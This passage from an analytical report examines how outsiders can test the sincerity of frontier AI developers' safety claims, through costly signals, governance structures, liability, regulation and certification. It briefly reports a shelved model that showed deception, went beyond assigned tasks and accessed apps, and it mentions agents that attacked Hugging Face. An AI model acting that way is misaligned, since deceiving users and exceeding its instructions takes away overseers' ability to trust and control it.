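OpenAI has good reasons to control what its employees share. A leaked training method could help a careless competitor, and a leaked description of a security flaw could help an attacker. Colleagues also need to write frankly to one another. If any employee could excuse a leak by mentioning safety, companies would avoid putting their worst problems in writing, and assessors would have less to read. An employer may have legal or privacy reasons not to publish the evidence against someone it has fired, so OpenAI's refusal to give details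 is only weak evidence that its case is poor.

The harm from a disclosure depends heavily on who receives it. METR had already agreed to let OpenAI redact its report, so an unauthorised detail passed to METR was much less likely to reach a competitor than one passed to a reporter. Investigations also depend heavily on discussing odd findings with someone inside the company. A company can require staff to log what they share, but if it dismisses someone for sharing too much and never faults anyone for sharing too little, employees will learn to say very little.

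The dismissals deter OpenAI's remaining employees even if the company's accusations are true, because those employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong and can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves. Korbak and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in saying so, wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Unlike a clear rule, which deters only the conduct it forbids, an unexplained dismissal also deters people from doing things the company wants them to do.

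OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets. It could publish rules on what staff may tell an assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure, as the three requested. It could give dismissed employees written reasons and let them publish those with the confidential details removed. It could also bar the dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an outside investigator unless the board's safety committee hears both sides and approves. Such a review could expose retaliation and would do little harm to a company with good grounds for the dismissal.

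### What staff themselves believe

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of whether employees of frontier developers trust their employers' safety claims. The available evidence comes mostly from people who chose to speak, and their views may not be typical. For example, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition on the pace of AI development, but signing it doesn't show whether they believe OpenAI's risk reports. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or been afraid.

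A useful survey would ask all staff whether the company's public statements match what they see at work, whether they know how to report a serious concern, and whether they think doing so would hurt their careers. An outside body would have to run it so that managers couldn't trace the answers. That body would also need to publish the response rate and repeat the questions every year. It should report safety staff's answers separately if the group is large enough to keep them anonymous, because they see the most relevant evidence. If only 40% of safety staff trusted the company's claims, that would be worrying even if 80% of all staff did.

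## Accepting a cost: delayed models, withheld releases and refused contracts

A company can also support its safety claims by giving something up. In 2026 OpenAI shelved a model shortly before its planned launch. Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public, and fell out with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use its technology. The leaders of several companies also offered to slow down if others did the same. The sacrifice involved in these acts ranged from large to almost none.

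### When the sender pays

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, sorts costly signals by when the sender pays for them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | One of CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
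| Instalment cost | Later, while the commitment lasts | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At the start, though it can win some of the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

A sunk cost shows that a company cared about risk when it paid, but gives it no reason to stay careful afterwards. A company pays an instalment cost over time, so observers can keep checking whether it is still paying, though it can usually stop when it likes. Any of these costs is evidence of care only if a careless company would find it harder to bear.

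The report's case study of language models compared how Anthropic and OpenAI acted around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic already had an early version of Claude but didn't release it until March 2023. The report treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost and a sign that it wanted to avoid a frantic race. OpenAI published a long document on the dangers of its next model, GPT-4, but the report judged that the rush set off by ChatGPT overshadowed it. Helen Toner, one of the report's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the comparison. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, and the company later became one of its leaders, so it may have lost less by waiting than it seemed to at the time.

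### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

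By cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up whatever extra business the model would have won. That was probably a modest amount, because customers already had new OpenAI models to buy. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the gap lasted a month or two. But the cost wasn't trivial. Gangwar reports that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is valuable in a product meant to act as an agent.

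Anyone can confirm that the model never went on sale, but the reason is harder to check because outsiders can't test the model and have only OpenAI's description of the results. OpenAI could also reverse most of the decision without telling anyone, for example by reusing much of the model in its successor.

A company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a defective product, and OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it that day, so it doesn't look like a publicity stunt, which counts slightly in the company's favour.

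### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

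Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the usual gap is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. The net loss is smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and expects to recover some of the time, though far from all of it. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That may set Anthropic back as much as the delay, because it takes people away from capabilities research even while the computers are running.

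Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It lost little at first, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. It will lose more if competitors release better models during the pause. Both measures are instalment costs, and Anthropic can end either at any time.

Outsiders can see whether a new model goes on sale, but not when a training run would otherwise have started. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. That is reasonable, but it depends on employees feeling safe enough to speak. METR's team at Anthropic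 could give a better answer by reporting when the company had first scheduled the run and what it used the computing power for instead.

### A real cost with a small effect

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a slight underestimate, but still argues that the delay matters less than it sounds because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

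A delay can hurt a company badly and still barely change when the world faces a danger, because competitors keep working. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on day 100 and a competitor on day 103. If Anthropic is delayed by 42 days, to day 142, the world faces the danger on day 103, three days later than it would have. Anthropic goes from leading by 3 days to trailing by 39. These numbers are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but the example shows why the harm to a company is a poor measure of how much the public benefits from a delay.

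The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If the extra six weeks stop a thief from copying the model's weights, or stop the model from learning to deceive people, the public benefits even if the model arrives almost as soon. Nobody has published an estimate of that benefit, and outsiders couldn't make one without knowing what Anthropic fixed.

One of Anthropic's less dramatic promises may slow AI down more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland predicts that if this wait applied throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates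 that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, but the estimate rests on generous assumptions and is very uncertain.

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Someone who agrees with Lifland could accept that Anthropic made a real sacrifice and still think it was far too small.

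### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products in defence work. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

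The dispute put at risk a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that investors expected to raise $100 billion in its share sale. The designation probably costs the company much more because it can also drive away defence contractors, but the total is hard to estimate.

The refusal is easier to verify than the other acts because the government confirmed that Anthropic had insisted on limits. The government was Anthropic's opponent in court and had no reason to help it look principled. Anthropic may not have foreseen how much the refusal would harm it, so its later conduct is stronger evidence. It could probably have ended the dispute by accepting the government's terms, as a company that didn't care about the limits would have done, but it kept the limits for months and went to court.

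Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will lose money to keep some limits on how customers use its models. Some customers may have admired the refusal, which would have reduced its cost. The refusal is much weaker evidence that the company tests its models well or would stop training a dangerous one, since those decisions involve different people and much larger sums. Anthropic's sincerity also doesn't show that the government was wrong. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and a military has reason to worry about a supplier that could change a product during a disagreement.

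### Offers to slow down together

In September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access.
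2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, endorsed a possible pause in development the same weekend.

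The companies returned to the subject on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation that would apply to every frontier developer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities. OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen if one didn't.

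In these offers, each company agrees to slow down only if the others do. A sincere company has good reason to add that condition. Suppose two companies each gain 2 if both race and 3 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gains 0 and the other gains 4. A company that promises to slow down whatever happens could end up with 0, while one that promises to do so only if the other does will get either 3 or 2, provided each can check what the other is doing.

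A company that cares only about public safety might add the condition too, for the reason Anthropic gave when it weakened its pause pledge. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated that argument with a hypothetical developer that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. But the conclusion depends on how careful the developer thinks it is, and most developers probably think they are more careful than their competitors.

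Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so a public offer may be as far as a company can go without legal risk.

But a company that doesn't want to slow down can make the same offer if it expects others to refuse. If it sees a 5% chance that everyone else will agree, its expected loss from making the offer is only 5% of what it would lose by slowing down. In September, agreement looked unlikely. Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and few people expected China to cooperate. The offers are therefore weak evidence of how much the companies would sacrifice, though they make it more embarrassing to back out if others accept.

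A company could make its offer more convincing by naming the first limit, accepting outside inspection before anyone else does, and doing a small part of what it proposes without waiting for others. Anthropic has begun to do this with its embedded assessors and its 14-day wait. OpenAI also has embedded assessors, although with narrower access, and says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's proposal for shared limits contains no commitment that outsiders could hold it to if no other company agrees.

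### The selfish explanations

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Leading developers already employ large safety teams and host outside assessors, so a law requiring both would cost them little. Start-ups and developers that publish their models' weights might struggle to comply. The investor Gavin Baker thinks that Amodei was surely sincere in September and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business.

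Amodei's proposals count against the simplest version of this theory. They would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and internal use of its models, and Amodei wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A company that only wanted a friendly regulator would probably ask for less. Anthropic also told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. None of this refutes Baker, because a rule can both protect the public and help the company that proposed it. Legislators can deal with the danger to start-ups by exempting small developers.

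Another theory is that the warnings were marketing for a share sale. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes experts and former officials who thought the companies wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules at a time when they needed new capital. In mid-September Anthropic was about to file for a listing that investors expected to value it at $2 trillion. A warning can also serve as an advertisement, as with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a reputation for caution may reassure investors who worry about accidents and lawsuits.

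The marketing theory doesn't fit the timing of the November training delay well. Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to attract buyers to the share sale. Talk of slowing down can also scare investors, and Olson reports that markets around the world dipped on the Monday after the companies endorsed a possible pause. But a listed company still cares about its share price. The theory explains the September essay better than the delay, but it doesn't explain either completely.

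Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage. If everyone stopped today, the companies with the best models could keep selling them without spending billions to stay ahead. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a joint pause, but it can't explain why a company would delay only its own model, which gives competitors time to catch up. It also doesn't apply well to Amodei's proposed waiting period, because the company with the best model would have the most to lose from leaving it unused.

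OpenAI had a commercial reason to slow down as well as safety reasons. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. That same week, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. Pausing a training run frees chips to serve paying customers, so a pause costs a company that is short of chips less than it costs one with chips to spare. OpenAI's public statements don't show how much the shortage and the safety concerns each mattered.

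Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of unproven future threats is more comfortable for the industry because it draws attention away from current problems such as surveillance and the use of AI in war. This criticism applies in part to the essays, but less well to Anthropic as a company, because Anthropic fought the Pentagon over those two uses.

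### Evidence that would separate the motives

Amodei says that caution helps Anthropic recruit. He writes that many of the thousands of people it has hired joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then often become more interested in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, this is a good way to spread safety measures, but it also makes them less useful as signals that a company takes risk seriously, because careless companies that want the same recruits will copy them.

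For each act of 2026, the table gives a plausible guess at what a careless company would have done instead, and the evidence that would make it more likely that the act was sincere.

| Act | What a careless company would probably have done | Evidence that would point to sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Released it in October with a few more restrictions, unless it feared lawsuits or angry customers | Records showing that managers rejected a launch that would have been profitable and legally safe |
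| Delaying training | Started on time, or described an ordinary gap between runs as a delay | The original schedule, and records of how Anthropic used its chips in the meantime |
| Pausing general releases | Kept releasing models with the existing filters | Anthropic continues the pause while losing customers to a better model |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Accepted them | Anthropic applies the same limits to other governments |
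| Calling for a joint slowdown | Made the same call | The company accepts a specific limit and outside checks before its competitors do |

The last row is the clearest case where a company worried about risk and one acting from self-interest would behave the same way. An essay takes little effort to write, and both companies would want the public to read it, so reading the essays more closely won't reveal the motive. Internal records might, and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could uncover some of them, although executives who expect investigators to read their messages may choose their words accordingly.

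Outsiders can learn more from what Anthropic does in January. Amodei has said the company will postpone training again if necessary. If the security work is late and a competitor has just released a better model, Anthropic will have a strong commercial reason to start anyway. A second delay in those circumstances would be better evidence of sincerity than the first, especially if METR could confirm that the work was unfinished.

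## Making promises enforceable: company structure, law and industry bodies

Anthropic can end its pause on releases whenever its leaders choose, and OpenAI alone decides what happens to a model it has shelved. Outsiders can rely more on a promise if someone other than the company can enforce it, such as a trust or foundation with power over the board, a government, or an industry body that can punish its members. That power does little if the company can revoke it or if its holder would never use it.

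### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this wasn't enough because the legal form allows directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answer to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors struck the balance, and at a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

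Anthropic therefore gave a separate trust a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, which gave the trust board seats in stages and advance notice of major decisions. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust now elects four of the seven directors under rights it has held since February 2026.

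The seven founders control the other three seats. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve this before it sold shares to the public. The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, and ordinary shareholders split the rest, so investors who dislike an expensive safety measure can't vote out the board. This protects Anthropic's promises from impatient shareholders, but the founders could still break them. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the entity that holds it.

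The trust's power is indirect. Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can't ordinarily block a release. They can replace directors, who can replace the chief executive, but that may take too long to stop a release that is only days away.

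The trustees also choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. The current four are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, though trustees need less technical knowledge to see that managers are breaking a promise than to judge whether a model is dangerous.

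Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Non-founder employees receive shares that vote only on limited matters. Requiring their agreement makes it harder for the founders to act alone, but many employees own stock and may side with management in a crisis. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or overruling management, so outsiders don't know how it would behave in a serious dispute.

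### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, but it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee that can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's Preparedness Framework.

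The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated these terms before letting the reorganisation proceed. OpenAI also agreed to give advance notice of major changes to its governance. The arrangement is harder to undo quietly because two public officials know its terms and can go to court.

However, the foundation and the company started with almost the same directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, so most of the foundation's directors were supervising themselves. The main exception was the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board.

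An earlier OpenAI board did use its power against management. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty.

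| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the board | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote for three | The foundation appoints every director |
| Who can block a release against management's wishes | The board; the trust only where the company's own policy requires its approval | The board and the foundation's safety committee |
| Who can change the structure | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz | The foundation and company, after notifying two attorneys general of major changes |
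| Known use against management | None | Directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days; no known case of the safety committee halting a release |

### Statements in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes on its cover that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Instead, the law lets buyers sue if the document contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left out an important fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care.

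Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each when the registration took effect on 18 November. If a false safety statement came to light and the share price fell to $73 as a result, buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but did not mention its private doubts. On 2 November it added to the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic had repeated the August wording in the prospectus, shareholders could have argued that it had misled them. Fear of lawsuits may not explain the change, however, because research had moved on since the summer and METR was about to publish its own assessment.

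Warnings in a prospectus are weaker evidence of candour than they seem, because listing a danger helps protect the company if that danger materialises. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that Anthropic warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe. Any cautious lawyer would include such a warning. A specific statement about what the company has done is more informative because it could turn out to be false.

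Liability also makes companies reluctant to commit to anything. Mowshowitz read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would host embedded assessors unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for other companies. Even an accurate prospectus doesn't stop a company from changing its policy afterwards, because the prospectus makes it answerable only to investors, and only for what it said at the time.

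### What state and European law requires

Three US states and the European Union now regulate frontier developers directly and require them to report serious incidents. California also protects some whistleblowers. The table lists the other main duties.

| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
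| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Largely the same as California's, plus registration with the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states', plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models, and keep records for regulators |

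Illinois is the first state to require such audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement means a company can no longer choose whether to let an auditor in.

California mostly enforces promises that companies write for themselves. A large developer must follow its own framework, but it can change or withdraw a promise if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. But the EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks, and they can't rewrite that duty. The duty is broad, so companies and regulators can disagree about how much is enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives more detail.

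California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

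A fine that small can't, on its own, deter a company that thinks only about money. If following its framework meant delaying a model for a week and losing $50 million in sales, the company would make more by releasing the model and paying the fine, even if it were certain to be caught. A violation may still cost more than the fine, because it could help shareholders win a lawsuit or lead customers to cancel contracts.

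The EU can impose much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The EU can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which may worry a developer more than any fine.

Governments can withdraw a law, just as companies can withdraw a policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. But a company can't repeal a law by itself, and lobbying legislators to repeal one is at least partly visible.

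### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

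OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it didn't think this model could do.

OpenAI may always have intended this reading. But the case shows that a document drafted by the company can be hard to enforce, because unclear wording gives the company a defence. The Midas Project also couldn't take the dispute to court under SB 53, since only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. The attorney general, who has many other duties, has to decide that a technical argument about one sentence is worth pursuing.

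### Consumer protection law

A safety claim can be legally risky even where no AI law applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, which include claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Specific claims are much easier to prove false than vague ones such as "We care deeply about safety." If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger before release, but skips the test, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

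The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can obtain an order that forbids a repeat and requires specific changes. A company that breaks the order can face large penalties. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over claims it had made about users' privacy, which turned a voluntary statement into a duty it couldn't withdraw. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

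The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible consumer protection violations in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

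Investigators can subpoena records that an invited assessor would never see, and a company can't end the inquiry when it becomes uncomfortable. But officials choose whom to investigate, and a court had already found that the federal government retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude. The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, so a grudge against Anthropic is a less likely explanation for the inquiry as a whole. Still, officials can also use the power to punish false safety claims to harass a company that says things they dislike.

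Another drawback of consumer protection law is that a company can reduce its legal risk by making fewer definite claims, which would leave outsiders with less to check. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had already confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

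The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July he proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The proposed body would test the most powerful systems before release, and industry would mostly fund it.

The three companies at first wanted the government to take part. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that the White House drafted an executive order, but that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

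The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary commitments into specific practices, and certify auditors. By certifying auditors, it could partly serve as the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of this testing.

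Candidates for its senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but each would have a conflict of interest. METR might need certification from a body that Barnes advised, and Christiano already helps govern one of the companies that would have to follow the rules.

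In late September the companies still hadn't settled who could join the authority or set out what it could do to a company that broke its rules, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

FINRA is also a private organisation that the industry pays for, but its power comes from law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules and reviews its penalties. Nearly every US firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA, so a firm that dislikes a ruling can't resign and carry on trading. FINRA can demand records from its members, fine them and expel them, and expulsion would put most of them out of business. If an authority for AI were purely voluntary, a company could leave it and go on selling its models.

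Rivals worry more about who writes the standards. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but objected to those companies deciding what they should be. 李 reports that the authority's first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers that publish their models' weights. Those developers would not be tested for now, but might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. A rule that developers must monitor every user, for example, would suit a company that runs its models on its own computers, but a developer whose customers download the model couldn't comply.

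The leading companies can reasonably reply that they know the most about the newest models and that waiting for everyone to agree could take years. But a good standard should survive scrutiny by competitors, so the authority could let them comment on drafts and publish its reasons for rejecting objections. The White House Accord, which Meta and Nvidia signed five days after The Information's report, may also widen the discussion because its signatories agreed to develop standards together.

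The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* argues that Congress should authorise a self-regulatory organisation that can set rules, certify assessors, respond to incidents and enforce standards. Members couldn't simply leave, which would fix the main weakness of the companies' plan. If the government had to approve the rules, as it does for FINRA, excluded rivals would also have somewhere to complain. Without such a law, the authority could still produce useful tests and shared definitions, but it could do little to restrain a company that stood to gain a lot by ignoring it.

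### When everyone has to comply

A rule that binds every developer protects the public better than one company's promise, because it also covers companies that would never have made the promise. But following the rule is weaker evidence that a particular company takes risk seriously. If 90% of serious companies but only 10% of unserious ones would hire an auditor voluntarily, seeing a company hire one can raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it is serious from 50% to 90%. If the law requires every company to hire one, the estimate stays at 50%.

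The auditor's findings will still be informative, and so will anything a company does beyond the legal minimum. For instance, a developer could publish a full independent audit in 2027, a year before Illinois requires one. It could also make up for small fines by signing contracts that promise every business customer a month's refund if an auditor finds that it released a model in breach of its safety framework. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, refunding all customers for a month would cost more than $5 billion, so a company that expected to break its framework would be foolish to sign.

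## Certifying companies that use AI

A job applicant can't learn how an employer uses AI to sort applications by reading the developer's safety framework, and bank customers and hospital patients have the same problem. Deployers such as employers, banks and hospitals often buy a system from a vendor, decide for themselves how much to rely on its output, and rarely tell people which system they used. A model that did well in its developer's tests can still harm people if a deployer uses it for a task it does badly. Few deployers are likely to host an embedded assessor, so they mostly rely on cheaper evidence, such as certificates and audits.

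### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

In December 2023, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. The standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) covers a company's "management system", meaning its policies, its objectives and the processes it uses to achieve them.

Suppose a bank uses AI to approve personal loans and wants a certificate. It would go through roughly these steps:

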